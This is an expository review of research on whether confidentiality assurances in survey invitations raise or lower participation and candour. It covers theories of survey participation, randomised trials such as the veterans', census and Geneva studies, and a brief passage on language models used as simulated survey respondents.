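# Confidentiality assurances and survey participation: evidence from people and from simulated respondents

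## What a confidentiality assurance promises and how participation is measured

Most survey invitations include a confidentiality assurance, a statement that nobody will pass on or publish a respondent's identifiable answers. Researchers have tested since the 1970s whether these assurances make people more willing to take part, with conflicting results. An assurance may calm people who worry about where their answers will end up, but it may also cause that worry in people who did not have it. Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990), in *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, reported a small German postal experiment from 1988 in which 42% of those who got a plain invitation agreed to take part, compared with 22% of those whose invitation came with an assurance and a leaflet on data protection.

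Both reactions also appear in interviews. *A Proposed Model for Tailoring Confidentiality Information* (Edgar, Ridolfo and colleagues, 2018) describes 151 interviews in which six US statistical agencies had people read and discuss draft assurances. One reader gathered that "your privacy and confidentiality is very important in this study". Another reacted to the word "monitored", which the drafters had used to describe protection against hackers, by asking, "Was my house chosen because they think I'm a threat to the government?" A third said the text might make him feel better, but after hearing more about the law behind it, he began to worry about hacking, which he had not thought about before. The agencies used different wordings, and interviews like these cannot show how common each reaction is.

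### Confidential and anonymous

*Institutional Review Boards*, guidance for ethics committees from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, distinguishes confidentiality from anonymity. A survey is confidential if the researchers can identify a respondent, perhaps through a code, but will share that information only with authorised people. It is anonymous if nobody, including the researchers, can connect answers with a person. For example, a postal survey is confidential if each questionnaire has a number on it and the survey office keeps a list of numbers and names. The same survey would be anonymous if the questionnaires had no numbers and people replied in unmarked envelopes. A face-to-face interviewer can offer confidentiality but not anonymity.

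Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, tested both conditions, and one in between, on 324 men who had served in the US forces around the time of the 1990–91 Gulf War and had applied for disability benefits. About a third of the men got a questionnaire with a visible code on its front page. Another third got an uncoded questionnaire and a coded return envelope, which staff separated on arrival. The rest returned an uncoded questionnaire in an unmarked envelope and, separately, a coded postcard, so the office could tell who had replied without knowing which answers were whose. Researchers track who has replied so that they know whom to remind, and reminders bring in more replies.

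Leaving out respondents' names is often not enough to make a survey anonymous. Meidert, Meidert and Haer (2016), in *»Die Umfrage ist anonym …«* ("The survey is anonymous …"), give the example of a staff survey that asks for only one personal detail, the respondent's age. If the firm has only one employee of that age, the personnel department can work out who answered. Online surveys have the same problem with IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Meidert et al. treat these as personal data under German law because internet providers can link them to customers. According to AAPOR, American ethics committees have sometimes been more relaxed and accepted a web survey as anonymous if the researchers promptly delete the addresses.

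Survey researchers do not always distinguish anonymity from confidentiality. In two of their experiments, Hippler and colleagues tested a short assurance that promised anonymity, but they discuss it as a promise of confidentiality.

### From one sentence to a full page

That assurance was one sentence long. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a paragraph, which Edgar and colleagues print in full. The bureau promises to use the answers for statistical purposes only and to keep them confidential "to the full extent permitted by law". It also cites the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 and promises not to disclose answers in identifiable form without the respondent's consent.

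A data-protection leaflet is longer still, often a page, and describes how the researchers will safeguard the answers. Meidert and colleagues wrote a model text of this kind for online surveys at German universities. It covers who collects the data and why, how the team will remove identifying details, who may see the full file, what happens to that file afterwards and in what form the results will appear. The respondent ticks a box to agree. The closing lines explain that the university will store the respondent's IP address, which is personal data, with the date and time as a record of consent, and will keep it apart from the answers.

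Some assurances must also state exceptions. US researchers who expect a survey to bring up child abuse, for example, may have a legal duty to report what they hear, and AAPOR advises them to tell respondents this beforehand. A longer, more honest assurance can therefore give respondents more to worry about than a short one.

### Why invitations carry assurances

Researchers include these statements for ethical and legal reasons as well as to encourage participation. American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report of 1979, a statement of principles for research on human subjects. One of its principles is respect for persons, which Edgar and colleagues take to mean that respondents should have meaningful control over information about themselves. Federal rules apply this principle by listing what researchers must tell people before they consent, including the purpose of the study,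 its likely length, any foreseeable risks, the voluntary nature of participation, and the extent, "if any", to which the researchers will keep identifying records confidential. Institutional review boards, the committees that apply these rules, can waive individual items, and many surveys qualify for an exemption or a quicker review.

Survey respondents seldom sign a consent form. AAPOR recommends a brief introduction that covers the main points, after which people consent by answering. In its view, signed forms discourage people from taking part in ordinary surveys without protecting them from any real danger, and when the topic is illegal behaviour, the form itself may be the record that identifies a respondent. Some older experiments tested both confidentiality assurances and signature requirements, so the effects of the two have to be distinguished when interpreting the results.

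Consent rules also started the research on assurances. Hippler and colleagues trace the first American experiments, in the 1970s, to legal requirements that researchers tell people about the risks of taking part. The subject became more urgent in the 1980s because AIDS research depended on answers that could seriously harm respondents. In West Germany, the research arose from a public argument over data protection surrounding the 1987 census and a planned revision of the federal data-protection act. Drafts of the revision would have made assurances compulsory in surveys, and Hippler and colleagues wanted to know how that would affect participation.

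German data protection law is based on a constitutional right to decide about one's own data. According to Meidert and colleagues, organisations may not collect or process personal data unless the law allows an exception, and a university surveying people online must tell them what it will do with their answers and get their consent to process them. They wrote before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018, and expected it to change little for academic research.

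Researchers also have a practical motive for offering assurances. Response rates have fallen for decades, and in the 1980s German survey institutes heard more and more people refuse on the ground that survey data were not safe enough. An assurance looks like an easy way to answer that complaint. Since the rules usually require researchers to say something about confidentiality anyway, they often have to decide only how much to say and how to word it.

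### What studies count as participation

The most common measure is the response rate, the share of eligible sampled people who complete the survey. If researchers post 1,000 letters, 100 of them to people who have died or moved away, and receive 270 completed questionnaires, the response rate is 270 out of 900 eligible people, or 30%. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023) contains six versions of the calculation, which differ in how they treat half-finished interviews and people whose eligibility remains unknown. Rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable, but rates for two groups within one study are, as long as the researchers use the same formula for both.

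A response rate measures the share of people who actually complete or return the questionnaire. Many experiments instead record stated willingness, which is what people say they would do if asked to take part, and is much cheaper to collect. Couper, Singer and colleagues used both measures in *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*. One study recorded stated willingness in response to written descriptions of hypothetical surveys, and the other recorded actual participation in a real postal survey.

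Agreement to take part and actual participation can differ. In the German postal experiment, 26 people agreed to take part without an assurance and 14 with one, but 16 and 12 questionnaires came back. Nearly everyone who had agreed despite the assurance leaflet returned the questionnaire, and the gap between the groups shrank from 12 people to 4. Counting only agreements would have made the assurance look far more harmful.

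A third outcome is item nonresponse, which occurs when someone who has agreed to take a survey skips individual questions, such as one about income. The last outcome is candour, or whether the answers are true. Researchers can rarely check this, so they usually count how many people report something embarrassing, such as drug use. They treat a higher count as more truthful because people tend to give answers that make them look good (social desirability bias).

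An assurance can affect one measure of participation and not another, partly because people decide whether to take part and whether to answer a given question at different times. They accept or refuse an invitation before they have seen most of the questions, when they are thinking about how long the survey will take or who is asking. They may hardly have read the assurance. Edgar and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which respondents often skimmed it on their way to the first question. A promise about what happens to answers matters more once people face a question whose answer could harm them. Three American studies published between 1978 and 1982 fit this account. According to Hippler and colleagues' summary, assurances made no significant difference to whether people took part but made them more willing to answer sensitive questions.

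### Random assignment and the odds ratio

To measure the effect of an assurance, researchers randomly assign different invitations to people within one survey. Comparing surveys that carry an assurance with surveys that do not would be misleading, because the surveys may also differ in topic. A survey on drug use is likely to have a longer assurance than one on local bus services, and people may refuse it because of its topic. With random assignment, the groups should differ only in the invitation, apart from chance differences, which can be sizeable in small studies. Among the veterans whom Murdoch and colleagues surveyed, 65% of the postcard group had, by chance, visited a veterans' health facility in the previous year, against 76% and 81% of the other two groups.

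Random assignment gives a fair comparison of everyone invited. The comparison is weaker for item nonresponse and candour, because only people who reply can skip a question or lie, and the invitation may have changed who replies. If an assurance deters wary people, those who do reply will look unusually cooperative. In the veterans' survey, response rates were close, between 56% and 63%, and the groups answered the sensitive questions equally thoroughly. Yet the share who reported sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3% and was highest in the middle condition, which used a coded envelope, so disclosure did not rise steadily with privacy. Murdoch and colleagues suspect that the versions attracted different men, and that the differences in reporting may have little to do with honesty.

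Trials often report their results as an odds ratio. The odds of responding are the share who respond divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means that the first group responded less. Edwards, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a systematic review of randomised trials, give 1.33 for assuring confidentiality in postal surveys. Take a survey with a response rate of 30%:

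- The odds without an assurance are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43.
- Multiplied by 1.33, they become 0.57.
- Turned back into a rate, that is 0.57 / 1.57 = 0.36, or about 36%.

So the assurance adds about six percentage points to a 30% response rate, not the ten points that a one-third increase would add. The gain depends on the starting rate, since the same odds ratio raises 5% to about 6.5% and 60% to about 67%. The review's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.24 to 1.42, which would raise a 30% rate to between about 35% and 38%. For comparison, the review's odds ratio for paying people is 1.86, which would raise a 30% rate to about 44%.

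### Simulated respondents

Some researchers now put survey questions to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, and instruct it to answer as a described person would. The simulated person is called a simulated respondent, and the description is its persona. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one persona that consists of four facts (male, 34, bachelor's degree, income of $55,000) and also longer ones, such as a warehouse supervisor called Marcus who coaches his daughter's soccer team at weekends. The researchers add a prompt that contains the survey or the situation and collect one answer from each simulated person. They use as many personas as the original study had participants, matching their age, sex, education and income as closely as the records allow. They then compare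 the totals with those from people, since the aim is to match a population and not to predict any individual. A postal trial of survey invitations takes weeks and uses up potential participants, some of whom refuse because of the wording under test, whereas a model can test dozens of wordings in an afternoon. Li and colleagues include such a test in their benchmark, SP-ABCBench. Half the simulated people get a plain invitation, half get the same invitation with a detailed confidentiality statement, and each accepts or declines. No questionnaire follows, so the result is closer to stated willingness than to actual participation.

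## Why an assurance might raise or lower participation

### Benefits and costs

The case for assurances rests on the idea that people take part in a survey when they judge that the benefits outweigh the costs, as Singer (2011) argued in *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation*. That judgment can be badly informed. It can also be very quick, and on the telephone people may decide almost instantly, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013). Singer allows that people may use rules of thumb, and suspects that the default answer to an interview request was yes 40 or 50 years earlier and had since become no.

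She drew partly on what people said when interviewers described a survey and asked why they would or would not take part. People who were willing mentioned helping research, having their opinions heard, the topic or the payment. Those who were unwilling mentioned lack of time, lack of interest and privacy. In one web study, only three people, fewer than 1%, gave confidentiality or anonymity as a reason for taking part, compared with 2.4% in an earlier study with a stronger assurance. Many more gave privacy as a reason to refuse.

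An assurance may ease privacy worries, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to take part. It should therefore raise participation among people who have another reason to take part but hold back because of privacy. It should make no difference to people who find the survey boring or who would have taken part anyway. If assurances raised participation in a survey about bus timetables, where few people have privacy worries, that would be evidence against this explanation.

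The evidence for the theory as a whole is suggestive. In 2003, interviewers read descriptions of two real surveys, one on health and retirement and one on family growth, to about 500 people who were already on the phone for another survey. People were more willing to take part if they saw more benefit in the surveys and less willing if they saw more risk. But someone who has just said no may look for risks to justify the refusal, so unwillingness could be causing the perception of risk. Singer acknowledges that no experiment had yet shown that people agree only when perceived benefits outweigh perceived costs.

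Singer also cites experiments in which higher payments raised willingness to take part and higher risks lowered it, but payments helped about as much when the risk was high as when it was low. She concludes that respondents do not trade money for risk, at least within the range tested. However, the same pattern would appear if people simply added up benefits and costs, so the result does not count against the theory. A bigger problem is that the theory becomes circular if researchers infer the benefits and costs from the decision. Everyone who took part must then have seen a net benefit, and no result could contradict the theory. Researchers therefore have to measure benefits and costs separately from the decision.

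### What the invitation brings to mind

Groves, Singer and Corning (2000), in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*, added that each feature of a survey request, such as its topic or payment, has a leverage, which is how much it matters to a particular person. That leverage affects the person's decision only if the request makes the feature salient, meaning noticeable. Boyle, Berman and colleagues (2019), in *Topic Salience and Propensity to Respond to Surveys*, list a third property, valence, which is whether the feature draws the person towards taking part or away from it. Leverage-saliency theory grew out of watching expert interviewers, who stress whatever they think the person at the door will like.

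Suppose Petra gets a letter about a survey on public transport in her town. Each consideration has a weight, which is positive if it makes her more willing to take part. The weights are +3 for the topic, +1 for a €5 payment, −2 for the lost time and −4 for privacy. Each consideration also has a salience, from 0 (she does not think of it) to 1. In this example, she takes part if the weights, each multiplied by its salience, add up to more than zero. The letter mentions the topic, the payment and the length, so each has a salience of 1 and together they contribute 2. She barely thinks of privacy, so its salience is 0.1 and it takes away 0.4. The total is 1.6, so she takes part.

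Enclosing a data-protection leaflet raises the salience of privacy to 0.8. If the leaflet does not convince her, privacy subtracts 3.2 and she refuses. If it halves her worry, privacy subtracts 1.6 and she still takes part, but by a smaller margin than when nobody had mentioned privacy. A survey on household debt is different because the topic itself brings privacy to mind. The numbers below are invented, and the other weights are the same for both topics.

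| Survey and invitation | Salience of privacy | Weight of privacy | Total | Petra's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, no leaflet | 0.1 | −4 | 1.6 | Takes part |
| Transport, unconvincing leaflet | 0.8 | −4 | −1.2 | Refuses |
| Transport, convincing leaflet | 0.8 | −2 | 0.4 | Takes part |
| Debt, no leaflet | 0.8 | −4 | −1.2 | Refuses |
| Debt, unconvincing leaflet | 0.8 | −4 | −1.2 | Refuses |
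| Debt, convincing leaflet | 0.8 | −2 | 0.4 | Takes part |

Even a convincing leaflet lowers Petra's total for the transport survey, but it leads her to take part in the debt survey, which she would otherwise refuse. Someone who hardly cares about privacy, with a weight of −0.5, takes part in all six cases.

Tests of the theory have mostly concerned payments and topics. Groves and colleagues found that a cash incentive made less difference where community involvement already gave people a reason to cooperate. *Compensating for Low Topic Interest* (2007) reports partial support for the interactions the theory implies, from a web survey experiment with 2,152 owners of personal websites. Boyle and colleagues asked nearly 2,000 members of a survey panel about government surveys. Of those who rated a topic very important, 47% said they would definitely take part in a survey on it, compared with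 10% of those who rated a topic only somewhat important. These were stated intentions from people who answer surveys regularly.

Leverage is hard to measure because a clean test would need repeated, independent requests to the same person. According to Boyle and colleagues, Groves and others concluded in 2004 that this was practically impossible. A rougher test would be enough for assurances. Leverage and salience would explain little if an assurance had the same effect on people who worry about their data as on people who do not, or the same effect in small print as in the first line.

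### A promise nobody asked for

If a host announces that the fish is perfectly safe, the guests start to wonder about the fish. Hippler and colleagues applied this logic to surveys. Their argument goes as follows:

1. An invitation describes a harmless topic, and the reader has no particular worries about it.
2. The invitation also promises confidentiality, which does not fit that impression.
3. In ordinary conversation, listeners assume that speakers have a reason for what they say. Readers treat an invitation the same way.
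4. The likeliest reason for the promise is that the questions are more delicate than they look.
5. The reader now expects a more sensitive survey and is less willing to take part or to answer questions.

When the topic is obviously sensitive, readers already expect awkward questions, so they learn nothing new about the survey from an assurance, and it should at least do no harm. If they believe it, it removes some of their worry about the data. But they may still fear that the interview will be embarrassing or will remind them of things they would rather forget, which data protection cannot prevent. Hippler and colleagues therefore expected assurances to raise cooperation on sensitive topics, though not to the level for harmless topics.

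The prediction for harmless topics is the more contentious one, and their three experiments tested only that. The results would support the argument only if an assurance changed both what people expect the questions to be like and whether they agree to take part. If participation fell while expectations stayed the same, another explanation, such as the length of the leaflet, would be more likely.

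Interviews at the US Census Bureau illustrate step 4. Gerber and Landreth (2007), in *Respondents’ Understandings of Confidentiality in a Changing Privacy Environment*, asked 50 people to read draft letters for the census. All of them had a chance to look at the questionnaire first, and it did not ask for a social security number. Yet many came to believe during the interview that they must have seen such a question. Gerber and Landreth suggest that the stress on confidentiality made no sense to people unless the form asked for something sensitive. However, the interviewers had discussed confidentiality for far longer than people spend on a letter at home.

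*The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (Brough, Norton and colleagues, 2022) reports similar evidence from a field study and five online experiments on companies' privacy notices. Most managers expected the notices to make customers feel safer, but formal notices reduced trust and interest in buying. This happened even when the notice stressed objective protection or left out any worrying data practices. However, conspicuously leaving out privacy information also lowered people's intention to buy. This complicates the conversational argument, because it suggests that saying nothing avoids the problem only when people don't expect a statement.

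Expectations about privacy statements have changed since 1988. The inference in step 4 depends on readers thinking that the researchers chose to make the promise. Gerber and Landreth's interviewees had received so many privacy statements from banks, insurers and credit card companies that they saw the text as "typical" and "what you have to say". A reader who thinks lawyers required the promise has no reason to suspect the questions. Brough and colleagues expect something similar for shops, and told Beck and Sanwal (2023) in an interview that privacy notices should do less harm as they become more common and people pay them less attention.

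### Who makes the promise

An assurance can reassure only people who believe it. Some of Gerber and Landreth's interviewees thought the Census Bureau had good policies but doubted that it could carry them out. About six months before the interviews, the Veterans Administration had lost a laptop with data on current and former military personnel, and people in Honolulu and St Louis still remembered it. The draft letters mentioned prison terms of up to five years and fines of up to $250,000 for employees who released information, but this did not help much. Interviewees thought that people talk and lose things whatever the penalty, and a few expected the agency to give offenders "a slap on the wrist" and keep quiet. Others assumed that government agencies share data anyway. In a Gallup poll about the US census, 43% of Americans believed the bureau's confidentiality pledge, while half thought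 it would share their answers despite the law.

People who disbelieved the assurance did not necessarily refuse to take part. Several interviewees were relaxed because they had nothing to hide, but they expected others to stay away, such as undocumented immigrants or tenants with more people in the home than the landlord allows. Distrust matters most for people whom disclosure could seriously harm, who are also the people a sensitive survey most needs to reach.

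The effect of an assurance should therefore depend on the sponsor's reputation. A promise can reassure only people who partly trust the sponsor, because those who trust it completely do not need the promise and those who distrust it completely will ignore it. The same sentence could have different effects coming from a university and from a tax office. If researchers changed only the name on the letterhead and the assurance worked equally well under both names, trust would be the wrong explanation.

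Fear of the sponsor can also affect the answers of people who take part. Isani and Schlipphak argue that respondents in non-democracies may be unsure who is behind a survey and afraid that honest answers will harm them. They expect respondents who think the government is behind the survey to report much more trust in politicians.

Tone may matter as well. In the experiments by Brough and colleagues, privacy notices did no damage when they expressed goodwill, with a line such as "We care about protecting your privacy!" In one experiment, a notice with six words of this kind led to more interest in buying than no notice. Notices also did no damage when people already had a reason to distrust the company, presumably because there was less trust to lose. Survey assurances usually cite laws and procedures. The results suggest that these help less than expressions of goodwill, though buying a product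 is a different decision from answering questions.

### Embarrassment that a promise cannot prevent

*Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* (Krumpal, 2011) reviews research that separates three reasons a survey question can be sensitive. The question may be intrusive whatever the answer, as many people find questions about income. In the 2006 wave of a large German survey, 20.7% of respondents gave no usable answer on household income, against 0.3% on age. A truthful answer may also be dangerous if it reaches an employer, a spouse or the police, or it may make the respondent look bad. A confidentiality assurance directly addresses only the danger of disclosure.

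Respondents may worry about what someone in the room will think of their answers. In a study that Krumpal describes, 192 people read accounts of hypothetical interviews about subjects such as abortion and drunk driving, and rated how likely the interviewee was to admit the behaviour. They thought an admission less likely when family members were present or the interviewer was older. People also report more drug use and more abortions when they fill in the questionnaire themselves. Men usually report more sexual partners than women do, but the gap shrinks without an interviewer because women report more partners and men report fewer. Some interviewers hand over a separate questionnaire for the sensitive questions, which the respondent returns in a sealed envelope, but some people still refuse to fill it in.

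Krumpal distinguishes between impression management, in which respondents shade their answers to win other people's approval, and self-deception, in which they protect their self-image. A promise about data storage has no bearing on self-deception.

An assurance may still improve candour more than participation, because people usually see the sensitive questions only after they have agreed to take part. Even then, it matters only to people with something to hide, since a question about shoplifting is not sensitive for someone who has never stolen anything. This makes gains in candour hard to detect. Suppose 10% of people have used a drug and 60% of them admit it, so 6% of the sample reports using it. If an assurance raises the share of users who admit it to 70%, the reported figure rises to 7%. A trial would need about 9,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference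 at the usual 5% significance level.

If a confidentiality assurance works by easing people's fear that outsiders will see their answers, it should raise admissions of tax fraud or theft at work more than admissions of legal but embarrassing behaviour. Equal increases in both would suggest that assurances also ease embarrassment, perhaps by making the whole survey seem more professional.

### Promises that few people read

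All these effects are weaker if people skip the text. *Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies* covers seven online studies with 7,378 people. Between 6% and 8.9% could plausibly have read the consent form, depending on how strict a standard the researchers applied, and 17.8% could have skimmed it. In a YouGov survey of Germans commissioned by eco (2026), an internet industry association, 8% said that they usually read privacy policies in full and 43% that they normally do not read them at all. One of Gerber and Landreth's interviewees described such statements as "blah blah blah".

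Inattention dilutes the measured effect of an assurance. If an assurance raises participation by 12 percentage points among those who take it in, and only a quarter of recipients do, participation in the whole group rises by 3 points. Detecting a rise from 30% to 33% takes about fifteen times as many people as detecting one from 30% to 42%, so a small trial that finds no effect may have missed a real one among people who read the assurance. If inattention explains a weak result, making the text harder to miss should strengthen the effect, whether the assurance raises or lowers participation.

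Inattention probably weakens an assurance's power to reassure people more than its power to worry them. People have to read and believe the promise to be reassured, but seeing a full page on data protection in the envelope may be enough to make them uneasy. A separate leaflet is harder to overlook than one sentence in a letter, so it could put people off even if hardly anyone reads it.

### Predictions for harmless and sensitive topics

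These mechanisms can operate together. On sensitive topics, most of them would raise participation, so it is hard to identify the cause of a rise. Harmless topics make it easier to tell the mechanisms apart, because only warning and salience would clearly lower participation.

| Mechanism | Participation, harmless topic | Participation, sensitive topic | Candour, harmless topic | Candour, sensitive topic |
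|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance (benefits and costs) | Little change, since few people have worries to remove | Rises among people whom privacy worries hold back | Little change | Rises if people feared disclosure |
| Salience | Falls among people who care about privacy | Rises if the text convinces them; otherwise little change | Little change | Rises if the text convinces them |
| Warning | Falls | Does not fall; rises if people believe the promise | Falls slightly, as people become more guarded | Rises, but stays below the level for harmless topics |
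| Trust | Little change | Rises only if people find the sponsor credible | Little change | Rises only if people find the sponsor credible |
| Social desirability | No change | Little change | No change | Rises for answers that outsiders could punish; little change for embarrassing ones |
| Inattention | Close to no change, though a bulky leaflet may still deter | Close to no change | No change | Close to no change, unless the promise appears again beside the question |

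## Randomised trials with real survey requests, and what pooling them shows

Most researchers who have varied confidentiality assurances in real survey requests have found small effects or none. Some trials changed the wording of the promise, some changed the protection itself, for instance by leaving an identifying number off the return envelope, and others compared a short privacy notice with a long one.

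### Interviews about sensitive subjects

Singer published one of the first large trials in 1978. She drew a national sample of 2,084 people for an interview that covered drinking, marijuana, sexual behaviour and mental health, along with ordinary questions about leisure. The trial varied three features of the request:

- how much people learned beforehand about the content of the interview (two versions)
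- the confidentiality assurance (three versions, the strongest of which promised absolute confidentiality)
- a signature to document consent (none, before the interview or after it)

Combining these gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of the request, with about 116 people for each. This design counts everyone in all three comparisons. Singer could compare the roughly 700 people who heard one assurance with the 700 who heard another, because the other two features were spread evenly across both groups.

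Overall, 67% of the sample gave an interview. The assurance made no significant difference to that rate, but requiring a signature significantly lowered it. Of those who did not have to sign anything, 71% took part, compared with 64% of those who had to sign before the interview and 65% of those who had to sign afterwards.

With about 700 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of seven percentage points, so it would probably have missed a gain of three or four points from the assurance.

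The assurance did affect item nonresponse. People skipped few questions, but more than 3% left some unanswered, all about behaviour rather than attitudes. People promised absolute confidentiality skipped these questions less often than the other two groups, and some of the differences were statistically significant. Since the three groups had similar response rates, the assurance is less likely than in the veterans' survey to have attracted different people. Singer compared many questions, though, so one or two significant differences could be due to chance. None of the three features had a large or consistent effect on the quality of the answers. There were some signs that signing before the interview put people on their guard and that signing afterwards gave better data.

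The National Research Council tested a much wider range of promises in 1979. People heard one of five statements, ranging from a promise that their answers would stay confidential for ever to a statement that the answers would become public. Refusals rose only very slightly as the promise got weaker, so either few people took in the statement or few minded the prospect of publication.

People might also forget an assurance before they reach the awkward questions. Frey (1986) tested this by reminding people of it partway through the interview. Meidert and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that promising anonymity does not automatically lead to more honest answers.

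### The census form

By far the largest of these trials concerned the US census, which people are legally required to answer. In *Effects of benefits appeals, mandatory appeals, and variations in statements of confidentiality* (1996), Dillman, Singer and colleagues posted questionnaires with the content of the 1990 census short form to a national sample of 30,000 households. Some questionnaires prominently displayed an appeal to the benefits of the census, and others stated that the law required a reply. The researchers combined these appeals with two assurances of confidentiality, one more elaborate than the other.

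Completion rates did not differ significantly between the two assurances, and the appeal to benefits did not help either. The legal statement raised completion significantly, even when it appeared only on the envelope.

Sample size is a poor explanation for the null result on assurances, because even with only 10,000 households receiving each assurance, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points. The elaborate promise may have failed because people who doubted the plain one doubted it too. Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, lists some twenty focus-group and similar studies, published between 1978 and 1995, in which people did not believe or did not understand that the bureau keeps census data confidential. Such studies cannot show how common this doubt is.

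Other trials also suggest that pressure works better than reassurance. Edwards and colleagues pooled three postal trials, with 600 people in total, that tested mentioning an obligation to respond. Mentioning it increased the odds of response (odds ratio 1.61, 95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.22), which would raise a 30% response rate to about 41%. In another trial, with 4,447 people, a letter stating that the researchers were monitoring responses raised the odds slightly (odds ratio 1.15, interval 1.01 to 1.31). Readers with strong privacy worries should have been less likely to respond to that letter. But most surveys are voluntary, so their sponsors cannot honestly claim that the law requires an answer.

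### Questionnaires that researchers can trace

Researchers can also vary how much protection people actually get. In the veterans' survey, Murdoch and colleagues sent men a 25-page questionnaire about combat, sexual assault, childhood abuse and mental health, and explained in the covering letter how they would track replies. They expected more replies with each increase in privacy. The response rate was 56.0% for the questionnaire with a visible code, 63.3% for the coded envelope and 62.3% for the separate postcard. The p-value, which is the probability of differences at least this large if privacy had no effect, was 0.49.

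The researchers also gave half the men $10 and the other half $20. The response rate was 52.8% with $10 and 68.1% with $20, a significant difference (p = 0.007). Men who had a visible code and received $10 had the lowest rate, 43.6%, but there was no clear evidence that privacy mattered more when the payment was small.

The trial was too small to show that privacy has no effect. With about 109 men in each group, the 7-point gap between the visible code and the coded envelope is compatible with anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 20. The money produced a gap about twice as large, which a trial of this size could detect.

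Privacy may also affect who replies. To compare respondents with non-respondents without identifying anyone, Murdoch et al. put a small code on each questionnaire, disguised as part of the return address. The code recorded facts that many veterans share, such as age group and branch of service. Men who replied under the most private condition differed least from those who did not reply, so their answers may have represented the whole group better. But a man who noticed the code could reasonably have doubted that the survey was anonymous.

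Perneger, Cullati and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias*, surveyed doctors and nurses at the University Hospitals of Geneva about regrets over patient care. They numbered the return envelopes to track replies, and the first ones to come back contained unusually many refusals. They then drew a second random sample from the same staff lists and gave it unnumbered envelopes.

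| Outcome among eligible staff | Numbered envelopes (1,038 people) | Unnumbered envelopes (446 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a completed questionnaire | 30.3% | 35.0% |
| Returned it with the refusal box ticked | 23.1% | 17.5% |
| Never replied | 46.6% | 47.5% |

The difference in refusals was significant (p = 0.016), but the difference in completed questionnaires fell just short of significance (p = 0.073). The share of people who never replied was almost the same in both groups, so numbering seems to have led some people who would otherwise have responded to refuse openly. The covering letter had assured the numbered group that the researchers would not link the data with personal identifiers and would use the number only to track replies, but this did not cancel out the effect of a visible number.

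One weakness of the design is that the second mailing went out two months after the first, and only because refusals had looked high. If chance had inflated refusals in the first sample, they would have fallen in the second even with numbered envelopes. But the first sample was large, which limits the possible effect of chance.

Perneger and colleagues pooled their result with six earlier experiments on health surveys. On average, numbering lowered the response rate by 2.4 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 4.4). The effect was similar across experiments, although their topics ranged from drug use to the features of medical training programmes. There was no sign that numbering lowers response more when the topic is sensitive, but seven experiments are not many for testing that.

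Edwards and colleagues pooled ten postal trials, with 5,297 people, of identifying features such as a name or number on the questionnaire, and found no effect (odds ratio 1.03, interval from 0.81 to 1.32). Their result is still compatible with a fall of 2.4 points from a response rate of 35%, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.90, well inside that interval. Drawing attention to an identifying code may reduce response more than the code itself does. In one small trial, with 100 people, a note asking recipients not to remove the code multiplied the odds of a reply by 0.37 (interval from 0.14 to 0.96), which would reduce a 50% response rate to 27%. Leverage-saliency theory predicts such a result, since the note makes people think about the code.

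### Long and short privacy notices

Two trials varied the length of the notice and left the protection unchanged. Van der Haer and Meidert (2014), in *Undisclosed privacy. The effect of privacy rights design on response rates*, invited 2,623 first-year students at the University of Konstanz to a web survey about their studies, a harmless topic. Half got an email with a detailed privacy notice, and half got one with a brief notice. The detailed notice included a promise that the university would publish results only for groups, and a warning that someone could in theory work out a student's identity from a combination of answers.

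About 41% of the students with the long notice started the survey, compared with 42% of those with the short one. This fits the idea that assurances put people off harmless surveys, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with the long notice lowering the rate by about five percentage points or raising it by two or three.

All the students who followed the link saw the full notice on the welcome screen. For half of them it was in bold type, and half had to tick a box to confirm that they had read and accepted it. Neither feature on its own had a significant effect on how many students gave up before the end. Van der Haer and Meidert did find that the long email and the tick box together raised the number who gave up, and they put this down to the extra burden. Their figures do not fit that explanation well:

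| | No tick box | Tick box |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice in the email | 24% gave up | 14% gave up |
| Long notice in the email | 19% gave up | 24% gave up |

Students with the lightest burden gave up as often as those with the heaviest. The combination stands out mainly because, among students sent the short email, fewer gave up when there was a tick box, which burden cannot explain. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation as burden.

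*The Fine Print* (Bucks and Couper, 2018) had a larger sample and a more sensitive subject. Bucks and Couper sent a postal survey on debt and debt collection to 10,876 Americans on behalf of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The questionnaire had to carry a Privacy Act statement, which explains who may see the data and under what conditions. About a fifth of the sample got a longer version that listed more possible recipients of the data, including members of Congress and the Department of Justice, and mentioned that the agency might combine the answers with administrative records.

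Bucks and Couper thought the long version could put off people who read it, impress people who only glanced at it, or have no effect because nobody noticed it. The response rate was 18.9% with the long version and 19.8% with the short one, a non-significant difference (p = 0.34). Respondents in both groups were about equally likely to skip questions.

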